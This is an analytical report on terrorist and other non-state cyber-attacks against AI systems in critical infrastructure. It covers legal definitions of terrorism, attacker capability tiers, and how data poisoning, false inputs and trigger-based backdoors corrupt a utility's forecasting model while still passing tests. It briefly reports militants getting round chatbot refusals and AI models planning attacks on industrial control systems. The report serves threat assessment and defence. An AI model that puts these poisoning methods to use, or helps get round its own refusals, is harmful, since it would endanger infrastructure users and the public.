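# Terrorist cyber-attacks on AI systems and their training data in critical infrastructure

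## What counts as a terrorist attack on an AI system

A terrorist attack on an AI system is an attempt to corrupt, break into or deceive the system to intimidate the public or coerce a government for a political, religious or ideological cause. This report covers AI systems that help run critical infrastructure, which means systems such as power, water, transport and hospitals whose loss would seriously harm safety, health or the economy. The attacker is a non-state actor, which is a group or person acting outside a government's command. Non-state actors also include criminals, activists and insiders. They do not include state-backed groups, which a government directs, funds or shelters, whatever those groups call themselves.

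### How the law defines terrorism

Most legal definitions of terrorism include an act of violence or serious disruption, a political, religious or ideological purpose, and the aim of intimidating a population or coercing a government. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom has committed a seriously disruptive act, and may well cause deaths, but it wants money and has no such purpose.

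Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) defines terrorism as the use or threat of certain kinds of action, designed to influence a government or an international governmental organisation or to intimidate the public, in order to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The listed kinds of action include serious violence, serious damage to property, danger to another person's life and serious risk to public health or safety. They also include action "designed seriously to interfere with or seriously to disrupt an electronic system". Action of this last kind need not endanger anyone, and a failed attempt can still qualify because the test is what the action was designed to do. If the action involves firearms or explosives, the aim of influencing or intimidating is not required.

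The UK government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) explain the definition's breadth by referring to actions that might not be violent in themselves but could devastate a modern society, such as interfering with water or power supplies. The notes also mention disrupting "key" computer systems. The statute omits the word "key", so only the word "seriously" excludes trivial cases.

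Critics think the definition is too broad. The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025) objects to the word "influence", which describes much of ordinary politics, and proposes replacing it with "coerce, compel or subvert". The commission would also count property damage as terrorism only if it creates a serious risk to life, national security or public health and safety, or if the attacker uses arson, explosives or firearms. It would leave the clause on electronic systems unchanged. Under the proposal, wrecking a disused pumping station by hand would probably not be terrorism, whereas seriously disrupting a working station's computers could be, even with nobody at risk.

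British officials use the label "terrorism" more sparingly than the statute allows. The Bingham Centre notes that, under the government's counter-terrorism strategy, they reserve it for politically motivated crime that they assess as a threat to national security, a term that no statute defines. Any count of terrorist cyber-attacks therefore depends partly on official discretion.

European Union law is narrower about which acts count and has no motive requirement. *Directive (EU) 2017/541 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) contains a closed list of crimes that become terrorist offences when the offender aims to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation, or seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. The crime must also be capable, by its nature or context, of seriously damaging a country or an international organisation.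 Disrupting the supply of water or power is on the list if it endangers human life. Illegal interference with computer data is also on the list if it targets a critical infrastructure information system, with no separate requirement that it endanger life.

US law has more than one definition of terrorism. The homeland security definition, as reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, covers crimes that appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians or a government and that are either dangerous to human life or "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure". The infrastructure wording was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026. The criminal-law definition of domestic terrorism, as published on the US government site GovInfo, covers only acts dangerous to human life. Destroying a utility's control servers without endangering anyone could meet the homeland security definition but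 not the criminal one.

All these definitions depend on the attacker's motive, which computer evidence rarely establishes. A corrupted file looks the same whether an extremist, a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service corrupted it. Investigators usually learn the motive from other sources, such as a claim of responsibility or messages on a suspect's phone. Until they do, careful writers describe the act without assigning a motive.

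### Training, deployment and retraining

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose a water utility, a kind of operator that attackers struck in 2026, wants to predict how much water a district will use in each hour of the next day, so that staff can plan which pumps to run and how full to keep the storage tanks. Engineers assemble several years of records, called training data. Each record pairs a set of conditions (the weather, the day of the week, recent consumption) with the amount of water people then used.

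Training searches for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that best fit the records. Each record pairs conditions x with the consumption y that followed, and the model's forecast is f(x; θ). In a simple version, the training program minimizes the average of (y − f(x; θ))² over all the records. It starts with a guess, measures the error, shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether the records are true, so if they show low demand on hot days, a model that forecasts low demand on hot days counts as good by this measure.

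Many operators start with an existing model. A vendor may train a general model on data from many places, and the utility then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller set of its own records. Fine-tuning saves time and data, but the utility then depends on records that it never collected and may be unable to inspect.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which divides an AI system's life into design, development, deployment and maintenance, and examines the risks at each stage. Staff gather data and choose a method during design, then train and test the model during development. At deployment, they connect it to live systems. The model's parameters usually stay fixed from then on, so it turns each new input into an output without learning from it.

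Maintenance includes retraining, because models degrade. A new housing estate or a closed factory makes old consumption records a poor guide, so engineers retrain the model on recent ones. Each retraining can also introduce bad data. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet for operators from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), warned that the data people enter into an AI system may later be used to retrain it. It added that a model that learns from users' feedback can pick up false patterns from people who deliberately mark good answers as bad.

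Security engineers judge any system by its confidentiality, availability and integrity. For the forecasting model, confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the consumption records or copy the parameters. Availability means the forecast arrives when operators need it. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data, the parameters or the output, and it is unusually hard to verify for AI. With ordinary software, a utility can compare the installed program with the supplier's original and find any change. A model trained on false records passes that comparison, because the tampering happened before training and the installed file is exactly what the training produced.

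### Operational technology and the place of AI in it

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers wired to the equipment, do much of the direct control. Typically many times a second, a PLC reads the sensors, runs its stored program and sets its outputs. At a water tank, the program might start a pump when the level falls below one mark and stop it when the level reaches a higher one. Supervisory software collects the readings from many PLCs and displays them in a control room, where operators can change these marks, called setpoints.

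Email, billing and other office computing normally run on a separate network, which protects the equipment, but a demand forecasting model needs connections across that separation. It needs meter readings from the OT side and weather data from outside the utility, and its forecasts are useful only if they reach the people or machines that run the pumps.

How much a wrong output matters depends on the AI's role. The AI may advise staff, as when the forecasting model proposes a pumping schedule and an operator accepts, changes or ignores it. It may monitor sensor readings for signs of a failing pump, or network traffic for signs of an intruder. The typical bad output is then a missed alarm, or so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention to them. Or it may control equipment in a closed loop, where the model's output becomes a setpoint or a command, the equipment responds, the sensors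 record the result and the model acts again, with no human decision in between.

AI in Google's data centres has moved from advising on cooling to controlling it. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google announced that a successor was adjusting the cooling directly, supervised by operators who could take back control.

Public information about power and water is much vaguer. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the risk assessments that US agencies had written for each infrastructure sector, describes one assessment that listed ensuring the safety of infrastructure, finding operational efficiencies and supporting decisions as current uses of AI, and monitoring infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity for facilities and improving surveillance as future ones. GAO did not name the sector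 because the information could be sensitive. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means that outsiders cannot easily tell how many closed loops exist. CISC discourages closed loops where the stakes are high, telling operators to avoid relying on AI output for critical systems and to keep a human overseeing any decision that such output informs.

### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and failures

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sorts AI risks to infrastructure into three categories. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued them in December 2023, and GAO describes them.

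- *Attacks using AI.* The attacker uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyber attack, for example by generating messages that trick employees into giving away access.
- *Attacks targeting AI systems.* The AI that supports the infrastructure is itself the target, and the attacker manipulates it into doing harm.
- *Failures in AI design and implementation.* There is no attacker. Poor planning or execution causes a harmful malfunction.

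Australia adopted the scheme in 2025, when CISC cited the DHS guidelines and renamed the category of failures "Reliability of AI". This report covers attacks that target AI systems. It does not cover an extremist who uses a chatbot to help write malicious software that disables a substation with no AI in it, because that attack uses AI without targeting it.

Attacks and failures are harder to tell apart in practice. A drifting sensor, a careless data import and a saboteur can all produce the same bad forecast. An operator who assumes the fault is accidental will probably retrain the model, perhaps on the same records that caused it. There is also little experience to learn from. DSIT's researchers assembled 23 case studies of cyber-attacks linked to weaknesses in AI, but they reported that suitable real cases were scarce, and the set mixes real events with demonstrations of what an attacker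 could do in theory.

### Poisoning, intrusion and false inputs at a water utility

An attacker could use quite different methods to make the water utility underestimate demand on a hot day. The control room would see the same low forecast each time, but the fault would be in a different place, last for a different length of time and need a different repair.

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Here, an attacker changes archived consumption records so that demand appears modest on hot days. The change has no effect until engineers retrain the model, which then learns the false pattern and underestimates demand in hot weather, even though the live weather and meter readings are accurate. The fault remains after the attacker loses access, and reinstalling the same model does not fix it. Engineers have to find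 the false records and retrain without them, or return to a model from before the tampering. CISC notes that poisoning can also consist of inserting new data, and that a developer may build on data that somebody else has already poisoned. In that case, the attacker does not need to enter the utility's network.

Intrusion is unauthorised access to the computers, accounts or networks on which a system runs. For example, an attacker might use a stolen password to reach the server that produces the forecast, then shut the model down, replace it, or leave it alone and change the number on its way to the control room. In that last case, the training data and the model are both sound. DSIT's study separates weaknesses that exist only because a system contains AI from those that any software would have. A stolen password is the second kind, since it would work equally well on a server without AI.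 As with other software, much of the repair consists of shutting the intruder out and restoring clean copies. An attacker can also break in to poison the archive, and restoring the server will then not be enough.

A false input is manipulated data that a trained model receives while it is in use. For example, an attacker could alter a utility's temperature feed so that a heatwave looks like a mild afternoon. The model would calculate correctly from the data it received but forecast too little demand. The forecast would recover once true readings returned. However, if the utility stored the false readings and used them to retrain the model, they would become poisoned training data, and the fault might last until somebody found it.

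How well the law fits also depends on the method of attack. The EU's terrorism directive takes its computer offences from an earlier law, the European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Under that law, intentionally altering data on an information system without authorisation is illegal data interference, which closely describes tampering with the utility's archive. "Inputting" data appears only under a different offence, illegal system interference, which requires that the system's working be seriously hindered or interrupted. A forecasting model that runs on schedule but produces a wrong number fits this poorly. An attacker who publishes false figures that the utility's vendor later collects is even harder to cover, because that attacker has altered nothing on the utility's computers. If water supplies then failed and lives were in danger,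 the terrorism directive's separate entry on water and power could apply. Otherwise, the British wording looks like the better match for poisoning, since it covers any action designed to interfere seriously with an electronic system, however the bad data got there.

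## Which groups have the motive and the ability

A group threatens an AI system only if it wants to attack one and is able to. Many people who want a city to lose its water could not find the utility's forecasting model, and some intelligence services that could corrupt the model have good reasons not to. The intent also has to be fairly specific, because an extremist who wants to hurt a government must prefer attacking the model to attacking crowds, substations or pumps.

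*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), has a table of eight kinds of actor who might poison data, with the motives and capabilities of each. These are nation-states, proxies aligned with a state, insiders, corporate competitors, cybercriminal organisations, supply-chain actors (who pass on corrupt models or data, sometimes unwittingly), hacktivists, and low-resource actors such as hobbyists. Terrorists have no separate row. They could fit under several headings, since Hershkovitz counts small activist cells and lone individuals among the low-resource actors. But the hacktivist heading fits them poorly, because the hacktivists in the memorandum want to embarrass institutions or stop AI companies from copying their art, not to kill people.

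Hershkovitz does not blame terrorists for any of the memorandum's four main cases either. In one, from 2016, users redirected the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. The others are the manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images; a Russian-linked network of websites called Pravda; and a 2018 study on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

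Sources on terrorists and AI, from a 2021 United Nations report to interviews with former members of Boko Haram, describe people using AI or hoping to use it, but none documents a terrorist attack on an AI model. This absence of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for bombings because current methods often miss well-made poisoning, according to Hershkovitz, and a utility that found some might not disclose it. Still, terrorists who succeeded would usually want the public to know, so a hidden terrorist attack is less likely than a hidden case of espionage.

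### RAND's five tiers of capability

RAND, a US research organisation, published a five-tier scale for grading attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The tiers, OC1 to OC5, grade an operation's "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions for a study of how to protect AI companies' technical know-how.

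| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples RAND gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person with broad ability in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
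| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The tiers also differ in what an attacker starts with. An OC1 attacker has no hacking infrastructure, such as servers and tools from earlier jobs, while an OC3 gang has a great deal. From OC4 upwards, attackers also have state support, which can include legal cover or intercepted communications. Insiders are at OC3, despite having much less money and expertise than a professional gang, because they already have access and RAND judged that a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as one against a gang.

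RAND designed the scale for the theft of model parameters and left training-data poisoning off its list of attacks. A group's tier is therefore a fair guide to how well it could break into a utility, but a poorer one to how well it could plant false data on a public website. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks were feasible for each tier, the experts rated software supply-chain attacks highly at every tier. That category includes poisoning open-source machine-learning components, so the lower tiers may be capable of some kinds of poisoning.

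### Jihadist organisations

Jihadist organisations clearly have hostile intent, but their reach has shrunk. Tulsi Gabbard, as US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that al-Qaeda and Islamic State were weaker than at their peaks. Her statement, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), put al-Qaeda's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000 and Islamic State's at between 12,000 and 18,000, with their largest and most violent affiliates in Africa. She said Islamist groups had turned to propaganda and to inspiring or enabling individuals in the West after setbacks to their ability to mount large, complex attacks. She named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups as cyber threats to critical infrastructure, but no terrorist organisation.

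There is much better evidence that terrorists want to use AI than that they want to attack it. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a joint report by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and its Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), is an early example. Some coverage in 2025 presented the report as new, but it predates ChatGPT. In its survey of 27 representatives of governments, industry, universities and international organisations, 44% called the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes very likely, 56% somewhat likely and nobody unlikely. The question was broad enough to include fake videos and drones, and the report's list of malicious uses, which includes malware, password guessing and forged passports, omits data poisoning.

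Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, has since conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The University of Cambridge published the study on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

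The former members said both main factions of the movement used commercial chatbots to plan attacks, get help with weapons, improve their own security and review operations afterwards. Foreign jihadists, including some with links to Islamic State, trained selected commanders. Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, one for around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up AI units, which managed accounts, including paid subscriptions, and answered questions from the chain of command. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. The chatbots refused some requests, but the former members said trained users could get round this.

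These are the recollections of 27 people from one movement, and outsiders can hardly check them. However, Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and HSToday quotes at least one former commander she interviewed. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. All the uses of AI that HSToday lists support conventional violence, and none is an attack on an AI system.

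RAND lists "well-resourced terrorist organizations" as an example of OC3, but it also says that a tier's written definition overrides its examples. The OC3 definition calls for the equivalent of ten experienced security professionals working for several months. A large jihadist group could probably raise $1 million but would have more trouble finding the professionals, and commanders who need foreign trainers to learn how to use a chatbot are far from that standard. On this evidence, most jihadist groups belong at OC1 or OC2 for cyber operations and would reach OC3 only by recruiting or hiring specialists.

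Terrorist groups could plausibly recruit specialists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with numerous scientists and engineers, sought biological weapons and had limited success in making them, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Boko Haram's factions have given their AI units staff, equipment and money, so the units' knowledge can outlast the death or defection of any one member, and the units could take on more technical work later.

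### Violent domestic extremists and lone attackers

*Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026) attributes the terrorist threat inside the United States mainly to lone actors and loose networks, many of them with niche or blended ideologies. Fox News (2026) reported that the US intelligence agencies, in their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, also rank lone attackers inspired by extremist ideologies first among terrorist threats to the US homeland, and describe them as often using simple tactics that need little coordination. Gabbard counted at least three Islamist attacks in the country in 2025 and at least 15 plotters whom the police stopped. Roughly half of those plotters had been in contact with Islamist terrorists online.

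That ranking covers terrorism as a whole, so it does not show that lone attackers are the most likely to target a utility's AI. The preference for simple tactics suggests that they are not.

A few extremists do have goals that an infrastructure failure would serve. The FBI uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. CSIS notes that many of them seek mass casualties and, having no supporters to lose, care little about the harm they do to society. Unlike an organisation that hopes to govern a region one day, someone who wants collapse has no stake in preserving its waterworks.

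Their ability lags well behind their motive. A lone extremist without technical training is at OC1 or below, and only one who is a professional hacker would reach OC2. AI has so far helped such people mostly with ordinary tasks. For example, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates at school in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to the German broadcaster DW.

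### Ideological hackers

Politically motivated hackers have the clearest interest of any non-state actors in corrupting AI for its own sake. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that a model trained on them without permission learns the wrong thing, and the activists behind Poison Fountain encourage website owners to feed corrupted data to AI companies. These groups object to AI, or to how companies build it, and have shown no wish to disrupt critical infrastructure such as water supplies.

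Most terrorist attackers belong at OC1 or OC2, because they work alone or in small groups with little money. That may be enough to poison public data, since one skilled person can write a tool that thousands of others can use without understanding it. But breaking into a utility to alter its archive takes skills that such a tool does not supply.

An activist who seriously disrupted a utility's AI model could count as a terrorist under the British definition, though not under every country's. Gabbard told the Senate that non-state actors with financial or ideological motives were becoming bolder, but the faster and more numerous attacks she went on to describe were those of ransomware groups.

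### Criminals for hire

Criminals have little reason of their own to spoil a water forecast. Hershkovitz expects them to use poisoning quietly and for profit, for example by corrupting a bank's fraud-detection model so that it misses their transactions. They matter here because they sell their services. RAND places many individual professional hackers at OC2 and the best-known criminal groups at OC3, so a terrorist group with money could in principle buy a capability that would take it years to build. The specialists who reviewed the UN report raised this possibility in 2021, pointing to the existing market in "crime-as-a-service".

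Hershkovitz goes further and writes that criminal groups now offer "data poisoning-as-a-service". The memorandum gives no example of a sale, and its only source specifically on such a business is an article on a website called AI Competence. The claim may be true, but there is too little evidence to base a threat assessment on it.

Selling to terrorists is also dangerous for cybercriminals. Police already investigate ransomware gangs, and a gang that helped to cut off a city's water would also face counter-terrorism agencies and perhaps armed forces. Some sellers would refuse the job if they understood it, but others might never learn who the buyer was, particularly if the buyer wanted only stolen passwords or access to a network.

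### Insiders

An insider can skip the hardest parts of an attack. An engineer who maintains a utility's consumption records is allowed to change them and knows when the model will next be retrained. Colleagues also expect to see the engineer's name in the logs. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Two years later, participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently gave top priority to human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, careless talk and planting a candidate in a job.

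Both studies were about stealing secrets from technology companies, which differ from utilities. A water company may have only a few people who understand its forecasting model. This limits the number of possible insiders, but it also means fewer colleagues could notice that something is wrong.

Most insiders have no terrorist purpose. Hershkovitz separates employees who act out of grievance, and tend to cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited to plant subtle, lasting weaknesses. The memorandum lists state services, rivals and criminal syndicates as recruiters. Terrorist organisations are again absent, but nothing prevents them from trying to recruit insiders, and an employee can also adopt an extremist cause without being recruited. An insider with the right job and a terrorist motive is probably the most capable terrorist attacker that a utility's AI could face, though the number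 of such people is unknown.

### State-backed groups and Iran's Revolutionary Guard

State-backed groups have the most ability. Many of the leading ones work at OC4, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at that level. According to ODNI, states and ransomware groups try to get into US networks and critical infrastructure to collect intelligence, make money and create options for future disruption. Wanting to keep such an option and fearing retaliation both give a state reason to leave the equipment working for now.

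Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is hard to classify as either a state or a terrorist actor, because it is part of Iran's armed forces and the United States has listed it as a foreign terrorist organisation since 2019. Legal definitions of terrorism depend on the purpose of an act, but a listing applies to the organisation whatever the purpose of a particular operation. If hackers from the Guard corrupted an American utility's AI, US officials could correctly call it an attack by a listed terrorist organisation. It would also be a state operation, with a state's money, staff and legal protection.

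The label affects how analysts count cases and judge capability. Including the Guard in a tally of terrorist cyber-attacks, for instance by adding any of the 2026 attacks on water systems that investigators traced to it, would make terrorists in general look far more capable than the evidence on jihadist groups and lone extremists suggests, but leaving it out would be inconsistent with the US government's list. It makes sense to record the listing and the state connection separately, and to grade the Guard's capability as a state's.

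Iran's allied militias are even harder to assess. Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi group with close ties to Iran, has its own members and leaders, but its cyber capability could grow quickly if Iran lent it tools or specialists. CSIS thinks AI could make such deniable help easier, and that the current conflict with the United States and Israel gives Iran many incentives to consider terrorist attacks. But it also expects restraint, because sponsors generally prefer calibrated, deniable actions and may worry about what a militia would do with advanced AI.

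### How likely is a terrorist attack on an AI system?

Sceptics point to the weapons terrorists usually choose. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS, which describes most groups as technologically conservative. A new method costs scarce money, testing it gives the security services more chances to notice, and failure embarrasses the group. Guns are cheap and reliable, and their effect is immediately visible. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, with its main effects in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and operational support.

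The CSIS brief's reasoning applies even more strongly to data poisoning, which the brief does not discuss. An attacker who poisons records may not know when the model will next be retrained, or whether a routine check will remove the records first. Even a successful attack might look like a bad forecast on a hot day, so a group that wants to frighten the public would have to convince people that an attack had taken place.

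A group can spread fear without proving that it caused an AI failure. The UN report's reviewers observed that even a failed bomb conveys a powerful message, and CSIS expects extremists to make false claims of responsibility in the confusion after attacks. A group could therefore claim responsibility for an accidental AI failure, and the utility might need weeks to examine its data and show that the claim was false. A false claim would require almost no resources and no access to the model, so it suits terrorists' habits better than actually poisoning the data.

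Those who take the threat more seriously argue that poisoning is easier than other cyber-attacks. Hershkovitz writes that an attacker may not need to break into anything, because placing corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it can be enough, and that a few hundred poisoned samples can sometimes alter a model's behaviour. This argument is good for models that learn from the open internet, but weaker for a model that a utility trains on its own meter readings, which an outsider cannot reach by editing a website. A terrorist who poisoned public data would also have little control over which organisations were affected, or when. To hit a chosen city's water supply, the attacker would probably still need to break into a system, compromise a supplier or use an insider.

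Another argument is that AI now supplies the expertise that terrorists lack. Boko Haram's experience partly supports this, because its factions used chatbots in place of scarce specialists, although they applied the advice to guns and bombs. Juelich's findings therefore fit the sceptics' view that groups adopt commercial products to improve familiar methods, but they fit less well with the idea that adoption is slow.

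*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the cybersecurity company Frenos had tested how well AI can plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Frenos gave 10 models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a specific objective. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

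Frenos sells security to the kind of organisation these results would alarm. It did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the trials or tell whether a terrorist could get access to the three that did best. But the figures may be too low. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had guided the models with a fairly simple setup and that a more capable one could have improved their performance.

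The trials are evidence against the assumption that planning an industrial attack will always require a human expert, but they are weaker evidence about what a novice could do. The models began with information that a real attacker would have to gather, and they only had to produce plans, not carry them out. At a success rate of 36.2%, nearly two plans in three failed, and a novice would struggle to tell which ones. The trials also did not involve poisoning a model. In November 2026 GAO released the results of covert tests in which four widely used chatbots gave its investigators feasible attack plans, but those tests concerned physical attacks.

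A terrorist would need access as well as expertise. A chatbot can explain how a demand forecast works, but it cannot give an outsider permission to edit a utility's archive. An employee who already has that permission and sympathises with a violent cause may mainly lack technical knowledge, so better AI probably raises the danger from insiders more than from distant groups.

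## How poisoned training data changes a model

When engineers retrain the water utility's model on falsified consumption records, its parameters adjust to fit the false pattern, which changes its forecasts. The size of the change depends on what share of the records is false and what those records contain.

### From false records to a wrong forecast

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, which is its forecast of a district's water use in any hot hour. The archive holds 100 hot hours, and the district used 50 units of water in each, so training on the genuine records gives θ = 50. An attacker then changes 20 of the 100 records to read 20 units.

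Training minimises the average squared error, so each record in effect pulls θ towards its own value, and the pull grows with the gap between them. At θ = 50 the 80 genuine records exert no pull, while the 20 false ones pull θ down. As θ falls, the genuine records start to pull it back up, and it settles at 44, where the two pulls balance (80 records with a gap of 6 against 20 records with a gap of 24). The utility now plans for 12% less water than its customers will use.

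Genuine data dilutes this effect. With 980 genuine hot hours and the same 20 false ones, θ settles at 49.4, and nobody would notice the difference. The damage to a model this simple depends on the attacker's share of the data.

The result is different if every false record contains something that no genuine record contains, such as an unusual code in a field that is normally blank. With a second parameter, the model's forecast can be θ₁ + θ₂c, where c is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it is not. Training can now fit every record perfectly by setting θ₁ to 50 and θ₂ to −30. The forecast is then 50 without the code, which is correct, and 20 with it. This false rule is called a backdoor, and the code is its trigger. Adding a million genuine records would not remove the backdoor, because none of them contains the code and θ₂ affects only forecasts for records that do.

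Large models can store many such rules. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations, can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at normal ones.

### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal.

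Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. The simplest method is label flipping, which changes the answers (labels) attached to training examples but not the examples themselves. Flipping labels at random can do much less damage than flipping the most damaging ones, but finding those takes so much computation that researchers approximate them. Most successful indiscriminate attacks were on small models. The attacks that worked on deep networks without changing any labels assumed that the attacker could alter a high proportion of the training data, which Cinà and colleagues considered very demanding. They concluded that it was unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in practice. A model damaged this way is also likely to fail the tests that engineers run before using it. One variant avoids this problem by slowing the model down while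 leaving its outputs correct, so a forecast might arrive too late to be useful.

Targeted poisoning causes errors on inputs that the attacker chose in advance, without changing how the model behaves otherwise. The target can be a single example or a whole group, such as hot afternoons. Cinà and colleagues describe a method for attacking groups that was fairly quick to compute but worked better on some groups than on others. Attacks on a whole group are also easier to notice. In an earlier experiment on models trained jointly by several parties, poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a whole category 99% of the time, and ordinary testing would probably have revealed the attack.

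According to Cinà and colleagues, a group of extremists tried to poison Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled as Jewish baby strollers. This antisemitic abuse shows that people with extremist motives have already thought of mislabelling data, but it is poor evidence that they could attack infrastructure, because no infrastructure depended on the search results.

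Backdoor poisoning causes errors only when the trigger is present. A backdoored model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, whereas label flipping lowers overall performance, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A backdoor attacker usually has to alter the input as well as the training data, but can decide later which input to attack. *Witches' Brew* (2020) contrasts this with targeted poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data but must choose the target beforehand.

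### The two-level formulation

Researchers write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, slightly simplified, an indiscriminate attacker wants to

maximise, over δ in Δ, L(V, M, θ⋆)

subject to θ⋆ ∈ arg min over θ of ℒ(D ∪ Dₚ(δ), M, θ).

The second line describes the trainer and the first line describes the attacker.

- D is the set of genuine training records.
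- δ is the attacker's change to the data, and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker can make, for example only those too small to attract attention.
- Dₚ(δ) is the set of records that the attacker controls, after the change. The symbol ∪ combines them with the genuine ones.
- M is the type of model.
- θ is any setting of the model's parameters, and ℒ is the training loss, the measure of error that the trainer minimises.
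- "arg min" means the value of θ that makes ℒ smallest, and θ⋆ is that value, so it describes the finished model.
- V is a set of genuine examples kept out of training, and L is the finished model's error on them.

In the one-parameter example, δ lowers 20 records by 30 units each, θ⋆ is 44, and L is (50 − 44)², or 36. If Δ limits the attacker to changing 20 records and setting none of them below 20 units, no other choice of δ produces a lower forecast.

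In a targeted attack, the first line of the formula changes, and the attacker minimises L(V, M, θ⋆) + L(Vₜ, M, θ⋆), where Vₜ is a set of target examples paired with the wrong answers the attacker wants. The formula is the same for a backdoor, except that the examples in Vₜ contain the trigger. The first term is smaller when the model is accurate on genuine examples, so the attacker, like the utility, wants to keep it accurate on them. A successful attack of either type therefore produces a model that performs well in ordinary tests.

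Solving this problem takes a lot of computation, because checking any one δ means training the model again to find θ⋆. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early methods worked only where the trainer's problem had an exact solution, as it does for some simple models. Later researchers found approximations good enough to carry out targeted poisoning on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Many backdoor attacks skip the calculation. The attacker picks a trigger, adds it to some examples and relies on the model to learn the pattern during training. This takes less computation but may work less well or be easier to spot.

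### From spam filters to BadNets

Early research on poisoning concerned security software. An attacker who influenced a spam filter's training data could make it block legitimate mail. A similar attack caused a system that wrote its own virus signatures to flag harmless traffic.

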